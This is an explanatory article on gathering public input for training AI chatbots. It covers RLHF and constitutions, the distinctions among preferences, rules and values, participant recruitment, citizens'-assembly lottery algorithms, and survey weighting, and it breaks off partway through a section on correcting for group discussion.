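# Collecting human values for AI training through representative samples and group deliberation, and whether the results transfer across cultures

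## What it means to collect human values for training an AI model

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, which are programs that produce text. How a chatbot answers a question about religion, medicine or politics depends partly on choices its developer made during training, and those choices favour some people's idea of a good answer over other people's. In a small body of work since the early 2020s, researchers have looked for ways to let the public make some of these choices. They recruit participants, show them what a chatbot might say, ask what they think of it and why, and turn the replies into something a developer can train on. This research is part of AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act in accordance with human intentions and values. It borrows much of its method from opinion polling, focus groups and citizens' assemblies, and it shares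 their difficulties. A few dozen or a few hundred participants have to represent a much larger public, and values gathered in one country may not transfer, meaning they may not hold for people in another country or serve them well.

### How developers shape a model after its first training

A model is first trained to predict how an incomplete piece of text continues. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) point out in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* that doing this well does not make the model useful or safe. A model that can continue any text can continue an abusive one. Developers therefore train it again to make it more useful and safer.

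The simplest way to collect human values is to have people write good answers for the model to imitate. The dominant method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), relies on comparisons. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes it in three stages. First, raters, usually paid, see two answers to the same message and pick the better one. The developer then trains a second program, the reward model, to predict their picks by scoring each answer. Finally, the developer adjusts the language model until its answers score well.

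A common formula for the scoring stage, the Bradley–Terry model, sets the chance that a rater picks answer A over answer B at 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))), where r is an answer's score. Equal scores give 50%. If three raters in four pick A, the scores end up about 1.1 apart. The gap is the same whether every rater leans mildly towards A or three quarters insist on it and the rest find it repugnant. The choice of raters therefore matters. Smart and colleagues quote OpenAI researchers who conceded in 2022 that this procedure had fitted their model to the preferences of their own labellers and researchers, not to any broader notion of human values.

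Developers can also start from a ruleset, a written list of rules for a model's behaviour, which becomes a constitution when they train a model to follow it. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) summarises the original method, in which a language model reads the constitution and makes the comparisons that human raters would otherwise have made. The method has since expanded. Anthropic, the company behind Claude, published a new constitution in January 2026 and has Claude use it to write practice conversations, write answers that fit the constitution and rank possible answers, all of which can be used to train later models. The constitution mostly explains reasons and leaves room for judgement, because specific rules work badly in situations nobody foresaw, but it keeps absolute prohibitions for a few high-stakes matters such as biological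 weapons.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a comparable document that relies more on explicit rules. It has a small set of rules that no user can override and a larger set of defaults that users and businesses can change. Anyone at OpenAI may propose changes, and dozens of employees have written parts of the document. OpenAI has also revised the text in response to public criticism, but company staff approve each version.

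### Three ways of supplying the values

*STELA* (Bergman, Marchal and colleagues, 2024) sorts approaches by where the values come from. Under specification, somebody writes the principles in advance and gives them to the model or to the raters. Under inference, the model learns the principles from people's choices between answers. Elicitation means asking people what they value, in particular the people whom the system will affect.

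Specification lets outsiders read the values a model is trained on. The first edition of Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* gives a further reason to prefer it to large-scale human feedback, which is that explicit values are easier to understand and adjust. The weakness of specification is that someone has to choose which values to write down. Bergman and colleagues list the usual sources as expert advice, documents such as the UN's Universal Declaration of Human Rights, public input and, in some cases, the designer's instinct. Inference covers situations that no author thought to write about, but a large set of comparisons is hard to audit because no one can tell which principle a given choice expressed.

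Of the three approaches, elicitation most directly addresses the complaint about authorship. When Bergman's team at Google DeepMind held focus groups with four historically underrepresented groups in the United States, the resulting rules put far more weight on impartiality than developers' own rulesets did. Elicitation takes time and money, however, and it can be extractive, with communities supplying knowledge that mainly improves someone else's product. It determines whose judgement is used, but developers still need one of the other two approaches, a ruleset or comparisons, to train the model on that judgement.

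### Preference, rule, norm and value

These words mean different things, though writers on alignment often use them interchangeably. A message that Klingefjord and colleagues showed their participants illustrates the differences. In it, a user tells a chatbot that she is a Christian girl considering an abortion and asks what she should do.

A preference is a ranking of options. Suppose a rater sees two replies to the girl, one that lists clinics and one that suggests talking to her pastor. Picking the list of clinics expresses a preference but doesn't reveal the rater's reason for it.

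A rule is an instruction about what the chatbot should do or avoid. One relevant rule in Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) is that Claude provides balanced perspectives on controversial topics by default. A business that builds a product on Claude can switch this default off, for instance to let students practise debating one side.

Bergman and colleagues borrow a definition of norms as "behavioural rules supported by a combination of empirical and normative expectations", which means roughly that people follow them because they see others doing so and believe that others expect it of them. In some congregations, people expect a girl in this position to go to her family or her pastor first. In a clinic, staff expect one another to inform a patient without steering her. The chatbot belongs to neither setting, which is partly why its answer is contentious.

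Values are harder to define. Bergman and colleagues call them shared ideals about what is right or wrong. Klingefjord and colleagues want a definition that can guide a model's reply. Drawing on the philosopher Charles Taylor, they define a value as a criterion people use in choosing that is not merely instrumental. Someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend checks that it is open and intimate enough to talk. Only the intimacy counts as a value, because it reflects something the person cherishes. For the girl's message, their participants' criteria included whether the reply encourages her to decide for herself and whether it helps her find people in her life with more experience.

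A single reply can satisfy both criteria, though the first came from the "pro-choice" side of the argument and the second from the side of religious authority. Asking for values is attractive mainly because people with conflicting slogans may have compatible concerns. However, some of this agreement comes from how a value is defined, so whoever chooses the definition influences the result. A participant who believes that abortion kills a child holds a view about what is true and what is forbidden, and a criterion about experienced relatives captures only part of that view.

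Values also need to be supplemented with rules. OpenAI gives the example of "Be honest", a good value that does not settle how a model should act when honesty and warmth conflict. Its document therefore adds that the model should be polite but should not tell white lies.

### The objection that the target is too vague

"Human values" can mean so many things that perhaps nobody can train a model on them. Smart and colleagues read 94 highly cited alignment papers from 2016 to 2024. They found that 79% neither defined nor described values, 82% used preferences as a stand-in for values, and 91% named no particular group whose values the model should follow.

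These figures need some discounting. The reviewers found their papers by following citations to four well-known works on training assistants and other systems from human feedback, so a heavy lean towards preferences was likely. They also agreed only 75% of the time on whether a paper defined value at all, which gives a Cohen's kappa of 0.22 (0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement). Even with a generous allowance for error, though, papers that state whose values they mean are plainly a minority.

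*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) develops a more far-reaching philosophical objection. A preference records that somebody ranked one thing over another but leaves out the circumstances that made the ranking make sense. Some values may also be incommensurable, meaning they can't be traded off on a common scale, yet a reward score presupposes such a scale. The paper proposes holding an AI system to standards suited to its social role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, instead of aiming to satisfy preferences.

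Researchers who elicit values mostly respond by narrowing what they try to collect. Klingefjord and colleagues require that a value be understandable to people, clear enough to judge a model's behaviour by, and capable of being reconciled with other people's values. They find that statements that drew wide support in Collective Constitutional AI, an earlier exercise in public rule-writing, fail this test, such as "The AI should be fun". Under their definition, even "honesty" splits into several values, because one person attends to the limits of the evidence and another to whether the words feel true to who they are. Bergman and colleagues are specific in a different way, naming the groups they asked and asking about particular dialogues.

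In practice, collecting human values means recording specific people's judgements about how a chatbot should behave in described situations. These judgements are narrower than "human values", but other researchers can check them, which answers the charge of vagueness fairly well. They are a weaker answer to the view, which Smart and colleagues take from anthropology, that values get their meaning from a particular society and its practices. If Smart and colleagues are right, problems with a ruleset should appear soonest when a developer takes it from one society and applies it in another.

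### Why a survey alone may not do, and a discussion alone may not either

The cheap way to elicit values is to ask several thousand people to rate dialogues. They will answer, but they may not have a view. Ghafouri and colleagues draw on Philip Converse's 1964 work, in which people who were asked the same political questions months apart answered some of them almost at random. Other respondents have relevant concerns but form an opinion on the spot, based on whatever the wording brings to mind.

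Both habits appear in data that developers could train on. In PRISM, a collection of people's ratings of chatbot answers, one rater scored the same exchange, "Hello" and a polite greeting in return, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. A greeting doesn't call for a considered view, so a more telling case is a neutral answer to whether Kanye West is a good role model, which one rater scored at 87 and at 54. The answer could be read as balanced or evasive, and the score probably depended on which reading came to mind. In a second dataset, PluriHarms, where 100 people judged how harmful various requests were, removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests. The verdict can therefore depend heavily on which raters are counted, but the reversal doesn't show which verdict was right, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering would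 produce a better model. Most answers were steadier than these examples suggest. When two requests meant the same thing in different words, 71% of the paired ratings were within 15 points of each other.

Even consistent ratings don't include the raters' reasons. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. If each applies that reading consistently, repeating the question won't reveal the difference. A low rating for a reply to the girl considering an abortion could mean that the reply was preachy, evasive, or medically wrong, and each fault calls for a different rule. A comment box helps, but the person filling it in never has to respond to objections.

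Deliberation supplies the reasons that ratings lack, because participants explain their views and hear other people's reasons before stating a final view. Bergman and colleagues expect it to improve people's understanding of their own preferences, and the reasons their participants gave added detail to otherwise bare rules. But they spoke with 44 people, all in the United States, and they don't claim that the resulting ruleset is complete. The 44 were not randomly selected, and even a random sample of that size from the whole population would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points either way for a view that half of the sample held.

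People who have spent an evening discussing the arguments are no longer typical of a public that hasn't. Their conclusions are evidence of what the public might think after similar discussion, so anyone who trains a model on them has to explain why it should follow those views rather than the ones the public holds today.

A large survey can support a claim to represent a population even if many of its answers are shallow. A focus group can produce considered answers, but people outside the group have no obligation to accept them. Researchers try to get some of both benefits by surveying people before and after a discussion, filling a panel by lottery, or having a chatbot interview participants one at a time, as Klingefjord and colleagues did with 500 Americans. Each method still involves tradeoffs between depth and breadth.

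### The chain from a population to a trained model

Klingefjord and colleagues divide the work into eliciting values, reconciling them into a target for training, and training the model. In practice there are more steps. The first is defining the target population, the people whose values the exercise sets out to represent. A later step is choosing scenarios, the concrete exchanges between a user and a chatbot that participants judge.

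| Step | Error that can enter |
|---|---|
| Choose the target population | The choice leaves out people whom the model will affect |
| Recruit participants | Those who agree to take part differ from those who do not |
| Write scenarios | The cases miss what matters to participants, or the wording pushes them towards an answer |
| Ask and discuss | Participants answer without a view, read the question differently, or follow a confident speaker |
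| Turn the answers into a ruleset | Researchers misread a remark, or vague wording hides a disagreement |
| Train the model | The model follows the rules in training and departs from them elsewhere |
| Use the model with another population | The values do not hold there, or the same words mean something else |

Early errors are the hardest to spot afterwards, because a ruleset from a lopsided sample looks much like one from a good sample, and a developer can train on either without noticing a problem. Late errors can spoil sound earlier work. OpenAI gives four reasons why its released models do not fully match its own document: training lags behind changes to the text, it sometimes teaches behaviour that conflicts with the text, it cannot cover every situation, and a model may give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons and then behave wrongly in new situations. If a finished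 model offends the people whose values went into it, researchers could have recruited the wrong people, misunderstood the right ones, or written a faithful ruleset that the training failed to instil. Finding out which happened requires records from each step: who took part, what they read, how they rated it before and after talking, and which remark led to which rule.

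## Choosing whose values to ask for and recruiting the participants

Developers who want public input must first decide which public they mean, because that choice determines whom they recruit and what they can claim afterwards. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) describe an exercise in which Americans proposed rules for a chatbot and voted on them. They advise organisers to define the target population explicitly, because otherwise readers may assume that the results hold for everyone.

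### Users, a nation, people at risk or humanity

A chatbot's users are the easiest population to reach, because the company can contact them through its own product. They also know from experience what it does well and badly. But a chatbot also affects people who have never used it, such as a job applicant whose letter a recruiter asks it to summarise. A survey of users also leaves out people who tried the product and gave it up, so users will probably rate the current design more favourably than the public would.

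A nation is an easier choice of public to defend, because outsiders can check the sample against a census and citizens already accept many decisions that other citizens make for them. But developers sell the same model in many nations. Huang's team chose the United States partly because several of its members lived there and knew the country. That is a practical reason, but it doesn't give people in other countries a reason to accept the result.

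Organisers can instead ask the people whom the system is most likely to harm, but they must first decide what the harms are and who suffers them. Bergman and colleagues concentrated on toxic and hateful speech, and chose their four American communities partly for a history of marginalisation and partly because recruiting them was feasible. A team more concerned about harm to lonely teenagers would have recruited different people. The views of participants chosen this way are poor evidence of what the general public thinks.

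Humanity as a whole best matches the range of people AI reaches, but it is by far the hardest population to recruit. No register lists everyone in the world, and most people don't read English. A sample of 1,000 people in proportion to population would include about 180 in India and about 40 in the United States. Connected by Data's *A permanent Global Citizens’ Assembly* (2024) reports on a proposal for a standing assembly chosen by lottery from the world's population, following a first attempt around the COP26 climate conference in 2021.

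### Purposive sampling

Purposive sampling means recruiting people because they belong to chosen groups. The organiser picks the groups, writes down who counts as a member and decides what variety to look for within each. Recruiters then approach suitable people, often through a commercial vendor or a community organisation, until every group is full. Group sizes don't have to match the groups' shares of the population.

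Between November 2022 and January 2023, a vendor recruited 12 women, 9 Latina/o/x people, 11 African Americans and 12 Southeast Asians for Bergman's team. The participants varied in age, household income and place of residence, and each received $150 for about two hours' work. The 12 Southeast Asians were enough for two separate discussions, whereas a random sample of 44 American adults would have contained perhaps one, who would have had to explain the experience of being Southeast Asian to 43 others.

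But everyone had to speak English fluently. This excluded people who mainly speak Spanish, Vietnamese or Tagalog, many of them recent immigrants, whose problems with a chatbot may differ from those of the participants. The study also had no groups for other historically marginalised communities, such as Native Americans or disabled people. Bergman and colleagues acknowledge that even the communities they chose are large and varied, and nine people cannot represent all the differences among Latina/o/x Americans. Purposive samples are especially weak when recruiters fill a group from one organisation or neighbourhood, so organisers should publish each group's make-up as well as its size.

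### Quota samples from online panels

Survey companies keep lists, known as online panels, of people who have agreed to answer questionnaires for payment. To draw a quota sample, an organiser sets targets that match the population's make-up in a census, for instance 510 women in a sample of 1,000. The company invites people from its list and closes each category when it is full. This is quick and fairly cheap, so it is the usual way to recruit a thousand participants. But it reaches only people who signed up for surveys, and it controls only the traits that have targets.

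Huang and colleagues recruited 1,002 American adults through the company PureSpectrum and matched them to the population on age, gender, income and geography. They could not match on race because the company's tools did not track it. The sample may still have had the right proportion of Black or Asian Americans, but the matching did not ensure it. For privacy reasons, the team also chose not to analyse the votes by demographic group, so its analysis cannot show whether any of these groups disagreed with the majority.

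A second exclusion, based on recent exposure to generative AI, probably mattered more. Pilot runs had produced a lot of spam and unusable answers, so the team added two screening questions: what topics people had discussed with friends or family in the past month, and what news they had read in the past four months. Generative AI was listed among unrelated options such as TikTok and food, so people could not easily guess which answer would admit them. The paper's main text suggests that either discussing or reading about AI was enough, but its appendix says people needed both.

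People who passed this filter were probably more interested in AI than the general public, and matching on age or income does not correct for that. The team expected little bias because 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023, but the filter was much stricter, requiring people to have recently both discussed the technology and read about it. For communities with little experience of AI, Huang and colleagues recommend teaching participants about it first. That costs more than screening them out, but it keeps in the sample people who will be affected by AI even though they haven't followed it.

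For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI recruited more internationally, asking about 1,000 people to rank chatbot answers and explain their choices. The participants lived in 19 countries, including Mexico, South Africa, India, Kenya and Japan, and came originally from more than 50. About a third lived in the United States, roughly eight times its share of the world's population. The other 18 countries averaged fewer than 40 participants each, too few to say much about any of them. Participants could write their explanations in their native language but had to be able to read the material in English. OpenAI acknowledges that this and other criteria introduced selection bias.

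Whether a third was too many Americans depends on whom the sample was meant to represent, which the document doesn't settle. It mentions both benefiting all of humanity and reflecting the people OpenAI serves. Compared with humanity, the sample leans heavily towards Americans and people with enough schooling to read a second language. The imbalance may be smaller when the sample is compared with OpenAI's users, but readers would need a breakdown of those users to judge.

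### Sortition and its two stages

Citizens' assemblies, in which members of the public meet for several days to advise on a policy, choose their participants by lottery. None of the three exercises above reports using one. The method is still worth knowing because it limits the organiser's power to choose the participants, and researchers have studied its failures in unusual detail. *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual procedure.

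In the first stage, the organiser invites thousands of people at random. German municipalities keep their own population registers, so an organiser there has to choose municipalities and divide the invitation letters among them. *City Sampling for Citizens' Assemblies* (2025) studies this problem with data from the national assembly on nutrition. French organisers dial random telephone numbers. Typically only 2 to 5% of the people invited agree to take part, and graduates agree more often than others. Those who agree form the pool. In the second stage, a selection algorithm draws the final panel from the pool at random, subject to quotas.

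A lottery without quotas would be simpler, but a small panel can be unrepresentative by chance. *Boosting Sortition via Proportional Representation* (2024) gives the extreme case of a panel made up entirely of graduates, drawn from a population that is half graduates. That is extremely unlikely on a panel of 40, but about one in 13 panels of that size would have at least 25 graduates. A skewed volunteer pool makes the imbalance much worse. If three-quarters of the volunteers are graduates, a lottery without quotas will select 30 of them on average. In practice, quotas are ranges, such as 19 to 21 women on a panel of 40, because a panel that meets every target exactly may not exist.

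Quotas conflict with the other attraction of a lottery, that everybody has the same chance of being chosen. If few non-graduates volunteer, the panel needs most of them to fill their quota, so each one's chance is well above a graduate's. Flanigan and colleagues quote the political theorist Fredrik Engelstad, who considered equal chances the strongest moral argument for sortition.

### A small quota example

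Suppose a town wants a panel of four. Half its adults are graduates and half are under 40, so the quotas require exactly two graduates and exactly two people under 40. Twelve people volunteer, nine of them graduates. A plain lottery would give each volunteer a 33% chance but would seat three graduates on average. To meet the quotas, the organiser has to choose two of the three non-graduates and two of the nine graduates, which gives non-graduates an average chance of 67% and graduates 22%.

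Only two kinds of panel meet all the quotas. The pool allows 28 panels with two older graduates and two younger non-graduates, and 16 panels with one person of each type. The quotas do not determine how often the lottery should pick each kind, and that choice greatly affects some volunteers' chances of being selected.

| Volunteers | Number in pool | Chance if the lottery always produces the first kind | Chance if the lottery raises the lowest chance as far as possible | Chance if every valid panel is equally likely |
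|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduates under 40 | 1 | 0% | 22% | 36% |
| Graduates 40 or over | 8 | 25% | 22% | 20% |
| Non-graduates under 40 | 2 | 100% | 89% | 82% |
| Non-graduates 40 or over | 1 | 0% | 22% | 36% |

A lottery that always produces the first kind of panel gives two of the volunteers no chance of serving, though an outsider would see no flaw because the panel matches the town on both traits. If the lottery instead produces the second kind in two draws out of nine, everyone has at least a 22% chance, and no lottery that meets these quotas can raise that minimum.

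Younger non-graduates have a high chance of selection in every column, so a 45-year-old graduate who could pass for a 35-year-old without a degree would have a reason to lie. *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition* (Gambhir, Flanigan and Roth, 2025) cites earlier work showing that very high or very low chances of selection encourage this kind of manipulation.

### What selection algorithms do in practice

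Real organisers had a similar problem without knowing it. Flanigan and colleagues examined LEGACY, an algorithm the British Sortition Foundation had used for years. LEGACY fills a panel one person at a time, drawing each from the volunteers whose selection seems unlikely to cause a broken quota later. When run on data from ten real panels in Europe and North America, it gave some volunteers almost no chance of selection in nine of them. For a panel of 110 drawn from 1,727 volunteers, the average chance was 6.4%, but the unluckiest volunteer's was at most 0.03%.

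Their replacement, LEXIMIN, makes the lowest chance of selection for any volunteer as high as the quotas permit, then the second lowest, and so on. A real pool has too many valid panels to list, so the algorithm starts with a few, finds the fairest lottery over those, and adds the new panel that would improve fairness most. It repeats this until no further panel would help, then draws one panel from the resulting lottery. On the pool of 1,727, it raised the lowest chance to 2.6%. The improvement reached many volunteers, since across the ten panels LEGACY had given between 13 and 56% of them a chance below LEXIMIN's minimum.

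The volunteers LEGACY neglected belonged to groups that volunteer often, but rough arithmetic by Flanigan and colleagues suggests that this couldn't make up for their low chance of selection. In the typical case, the volunteer least likely to be selected had less than a hundredth of the average chance. To have a normal overall chance of going from the population to a seat, that person would need to accept invitations a hundred times as often as the average citizen. With acceptance rates of 2 to 5%, that would mean accepting more than 100% of them.

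The chance of going from the population to a seat matters most for representation, but LEXIMIN equalises only the chance of going from the pool to the panel. *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (2020) tested a step-by-step algorithm similar to LEGACY and found that it treated groups fairly only where they had quotas. An organiser who sets quotas for age and education but not religion therefore can't be sure that devout people will get their share of seats. Having too few of them would be a serious gap in a discussion of how a chatbot should answer questions about abortion.

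A newer algorithm is somewhat better at this. De Azevedo and Gölz (2026), in *Maximally Random Sortition*, point out that the fairest lottery found by LEXIMIN may use only a few distinct panels, so some volunteers nearly always serve together or never do. Their algorithm makes every valid panel equally likely, as in the last column of the table. It is equivalent to drawing names at random until a panel meets the quotas, but it is fast enough to use, and it worked on 78 of 86 real pools. When they withheld one category of quotas, such as age, their panels were more likely to meet those quotas by chance than panels from LEXIMIN-type algorithms. However, individual volunteers' chances of being selected are less equal.

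The choice between LEXIMIN and equally likely panels depends on which complaint the organiser most wants to be able to answer. LEXIMIN better answers volunteers who ask whether they had a fair chance, while equally likely panels better answer critics who worry about traits without quotas. Either method is easier to trust if outsiders can watch the draw. For an assembly in Michigan, Flanigan's team helped turn LEXIMIN's output into a list of 1,000 numbered panels. Lottery machines drew three digits in public to choose one, and all the volunteers could look up how many of the panels they were on.

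### Dropouts and replacements

A balanced panel can become unbalanced before its first session, because months may pass after the draw and some people drop out. In *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies*, Assos, Baharav and colleagues (2025) found that young people, Indigenous people, racial minorities, people in less permanent housing and those with the least education dropped out at higher rates across 25 assemblies in the United States and Canada. These are often people whom quotas are meant to bring in. The researchers suggest that people with less money find it harder to attend when a child is sick or they have an extra shift at work.

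If the first kind of panel in the example above is drawn and one of the younger non-graduates withdraws, the only non-graduate left in the pool is over 40, so any replacement breaks either the education quota or the age quota. On a larger panel the damage is less obvious but even harder to repair, because most dropouts happen at the last minute. Organisers therefore arrange alternates, or reserves, in advance. Some select a second panel by the same method, but they then pay for many reserves who are not needed and take no account of who is likely to leave.

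Assos and colleagues estimate each panellist's probability of dropping out from past assemblies, simulate 300 possible sets of dropouts and pick the reserves who would best restore the quotas on average. When the simulations assumed these estimates were correct, reserves numbering half the panel did as well as choosing replacements freely from the entire pool. On actual dropouts from three American assemblies, however, a version that gave everyone the same probability did better in two, although one of those two had only a single dropout. This simpler version still generally beat the organisers' usual approach, so working out which combinations of traits the reserves should have seems useful even without good predictions of who will drop out.

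Gambhir and colleagues draw a panel large enough to allow for some dropouts, instead of keeping separate reserves. Their method accounts for people dropping out together, such as when bad weather keeps many at home. It also lets the organiser set a minimum and maximum chance of selection for every volunteer, whereas the earlier method can guarantee one person a place instead of leaving it to chance. In their tests, preparing for dropout predictions much less accurate than the ones they had tended to give worse results than preparing too little. Tighter limits on people's chances of selection steadily worsened the match to the quotas.

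Absences can also be a problem for focus groups that don't recruit by lottery. Bergman's groups had four to six members, so one absence would have removed about a fifth of the people in the discussion.

### Should the participants be statistically representative?

All of these algorithms are based on the assumption that the panel should resemble the population. Moats and Ganguly (2025) question that assumption in *Bringing AI participation down to scale*. They reviewed a 2023 programme in which OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to test methods of public participation, and interviewed or corresponded with members of about half the teams. Klingefjord's exercise with 500 Americans was one of the ten projects. OpenAI required at least 500 participants per experiment, and almost all the teams had a representative sample vote on statements.

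According to Moats and Ganguly, small groups remain marginal in such exercises because larger blocs outvote them, and organisers may address them in the wrong language or arrive with fixed ideas about what concerns them. Small groups do have few votes. A group that makes up 1% of a country gets ten places in a perfectly representative sample of 1,000 and will usually get none on a panel of 40. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) similarly objects that Collective Constitutional AI amounts to a kind of majority rule. Huang and colleagues guarded against this by favouring statements that both of the sample's main opinion groups accepted. But each group had hundreds of members, so this did little to protect a community of ten.

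Moats and Ganguly would rather work with particular communities, some of whose members could take part as chosen representatives with a stake in the outcome. They tried this on a small scale with teachers in Kolkata, who used ChatGPT to write quiz questions. The researchers expected complaints about Western examples or clumsy stereotypes of India, but these didn't bother the teachers much. One worried instead that if schools across the country used the same tool, students would learn to predict the questions. This illustrates how a specific group doing a specific task can raise a problem the organisers had not foreseen. But they recruited the teachers through personal contacts for an informal session with no comparison group, so it can't show that a representative sample would have missed the problem.

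The case for representative samples depends on what the organiser wants to claim. Flanigan and colleagues describe the ideal assembly as a microcosm of society, whose discussion stands in for one that the whole population could never hold. If a developer is setting a default that everyone in a country will encounter, the general public has a strong claim to be heard, and a sample drawn to published targets lets critics check that the public was represented. Critics have no such check on handpicked communities, and an organiser can influence the result by deciding which communities count and who speaks for them. The groups' demands also don't show how many other people would object. Moats and Ganguly themselves call representative publics a good start.

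Both sides also have to deal with people who don't want to take part. OpenAI noted after its programme that people with anxieties about AI were perhaps less willing to join. Organisers could meet every demographic quota, or fill every place in a community's focus group, without noticing that these people were missing. Organisers can at least ask about attitudes to AI when they invite people and set quotas for those attitudes, much as assemblies do for political opinion.

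Mixed designs can partly satisfy both sides. One is oversampling, or recruiting more members of a small group than its share of the population would give. The organiser might recruit 100 members of the 1% group instead of ten, report their views separately, and count each of their answers as a tenth when estimating the view of the whole country. The sample is then large enough to show what the group's members think and where they disagree, while their answers still carry only 1% of the weight in the national estimate.

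Bergman's team held separate discussions with each community and did not put the rules to a general vote, so a concern that only one community raised could still become a rule. Inclusive AI, one of the ten teams in OpenAI's programme, similarly worked with disabled people in the United States and with people from the Global South. Another of those teams, Ubuntu-AI, later proposed a "fractal" arrangement, in which local discussions follow their own procedures and feed into a central one.

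Lottery panels can include small groups as well. An organiser can raise a group's lower quota above its proportional share, though this makes chances less equal for everyone else, or can spread the group's seats over several panels. *Temporal Panel Selection in Ongoing Citizens' Assemblies* (2026) sets out conditions under which a series of panels is representative together, while everyone keeps the same overall chance of serving. A group making up 1% of the population would rarely get a seat on a single panel of 40, but would be due two seats over five panels. That suits developers who revise their rules regularly, but if the two members served on different panels, each would still be the only person from the group on their panel.

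For a general-purpose chatbot, the most defensible arrangement is probably to have a representative sample judge the defaults and separately recruited groups look for harms that the majority would not notice. The two will sometimes disagree. If a small group objects to a rule that most people support, the objection could block the rule, force a revision or only go on record. The organiser should say which will happen before recruiting anyone.

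## Checking the quality of the sample with statistics

A carefully recruited sample can still differ from the target population, by chance or because of who agreed to take part. Statistical checks can measure some of these differences, and most of the checks build on the margin of error. If an organiser draws n people at random and a share p of them hold some view, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). In about 95 of every 100 such samples, the true share lies within that distance of the sample's share. For 1,000 people who split evenly, the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR, 2016) calculates a margin of 3.1 percentage points either way. The margin covers only chance error from random selection, so a sample with a small margin can still be badly wrong.

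### Comparing the sample with the population

The usual first check compares the sample with a census. If a share P of the population has some trait, a z-score measures the gap between the sample and the population in standard errors: z = (sample share − P) / √(P(1 − P)/n), where n is the sample size. Chance alone would put z beyond 1.96 in either direction about one time in 20. Suppose 35% of a country's adults are graduates, but 41% of 1,000 participants are. The standard error is 1.5 percentage points, so z is about 4, and chance almost certainly doesn't explain the extra graduates.

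With 44 participants, the standard error would be 7.2 points, and the same gap would not be statistically significant. A small sample that passes the test may therefore still be unrepresentative. The test is also pointless for any trait that had a quota, because the recruiters chose participants to match the population on that trait.

Even expensive surveys can fail this comparison. *Probability and Nonprobability Samples in Surveys* (Bailey and Brick, 2024) describes a poll by the Pew Research Center, a large American polling organisation, that contacted people at random. Among those who answered, the share of young people was 10 percentage points too low and the share with postgraduate degrees was 12 points too high.

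A sample can also match the population on age and schooling but differ in outlook. To check for this, organisers can copy a question or two from a large, well-run survey and compare the answers. If Huang and colleagues had asked a standard question about attitudes to AI, they would have seen how far their screening questions had skewed the sample.

*Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) includes a check of this kind. In October 2023, Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab held a weekend of online discussions about how chatbots should behave, with 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Before the event, the participants and a control group that only answered surveys rated 36 proposals from 0 to 10. The two groups differed significantly on one proposal in the United States, two in Spain and three in Brazil. Chance alone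 would produce about two significant differences in 36 tests.

In Germany, the participants and the control group differed on 13 items, although they were similar in age, gender and schooling. The largest difference was on whether informed users should be free to use chatbots as they like, including for romance. The participants averaged 3.8 and the control group 4.8. Chang and colleagues consider the differences small, and both groups were on the same side of the midpoint. But 13 differences are far too many to be due to chance, and the demographic comparisons did not reveal them.

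This check also could not show how people interested in the discussions differed from those who were not. The polling company YouGov had interviewed 16,344 people, and both groups came from the 5,476 who said they were interested. A better check would compare the participants with everyone who answered the first questionnaire.

### Weighting the answers

When a sample has too many of one kind of person, analysts can count each of their answers for less. A person's weight is their group's share of the population divided by its share of the sample. Suppose 700 of 1,000 participants are graduates in a country where half the adults are. Each graduate gets a weight of 0.5/0.7, or 0.71, and each non-graduate gets 0.5/0.3, or 1.67. To match several traits at once, analysts commonly use raking, which means adjusting the weights to fit one trait, then the next, and repeating until the weighted sample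 fits them all. YouGov raked the Meta samples on age combined with gender, and on education.

Weighting makes the estimate less precise because it relies more heavily on fewer people. The statistician Leslie Kish's effective sample size measures this loss as the square of the sum of the weights, divided by the sum of the squared weights. In the example that is 1,000² / 1,190, or 840, so the 1,000 participants give the precision of 840 people drawn at random, and the margin of error grows from 3.1 to 3.4 points. AAPOR expresses the same correction as a design effect, the factor by which the effective sample shrinks. It equals 1 + (standard deviation of the weights / their mean)², or 1.19 here.

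The formula is also useful for judging a planned sample. In OpenAI's international exercise, weighting the Americans down from a third of the sample to 4%, their share of the world's population, would leave an effective sample of about 720, even if everyone else were in perfect proportion. People in countries with no participants would still be unrepresented. Oversampling a small minority reduces the effective sample only slightly. If a sample of 1,090 people includes 100 members of a 1% group, each counted as a tenth of a person, the effective sample is still about 1,009.

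Kish's formula measures how much precision is lost to weighting, but it can't show whether the weighting corrected the sample's bias. That depends on whether, within each category, the people who took part think like those who did not. In the example, weighting assumes that the 300 non-graduates who agreed to talk about AI think like the non-graduates who would rather not.

Pew Research Center tested how well weighting corrects volunteer samples by comparing their results with reliable population figures. Weighting on demographics alone reduced the average error only from 8.4 percentage points to 7.6. Adding political variables, such as party, removed another 1.4 points on average. Increasing the sample from 2,000 volunteers to 8,000 cut the calculated margin of error from 1.8 points to 0.5, but the average bias stayed at 6.3. A truly random sample of about 40 people would be off by that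 much on average on an evenly split question.

These results weaken Chang and colleagues' claim that weighting makes their findings generalise to all four countries. Weights based on age, gender and education can't correct for a sample with an unusual interest in chatbots. For questions about AI, it would make sense to also weight on AI use and on politics or religion where trustworthy population figures exist.

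### Allowing for people who talked together

All the formulas above assume that each answer is independent. That is no longer true after a discussion, because one persuasive speaker may have changed five other people's answers. The correction is another design effect, 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of people in each group and ρ (rho) measures how alike the answers within a group are. ρ is 0 when group members' answers are no more alike than those of people in different groups, and 1 when every group is unanimous.

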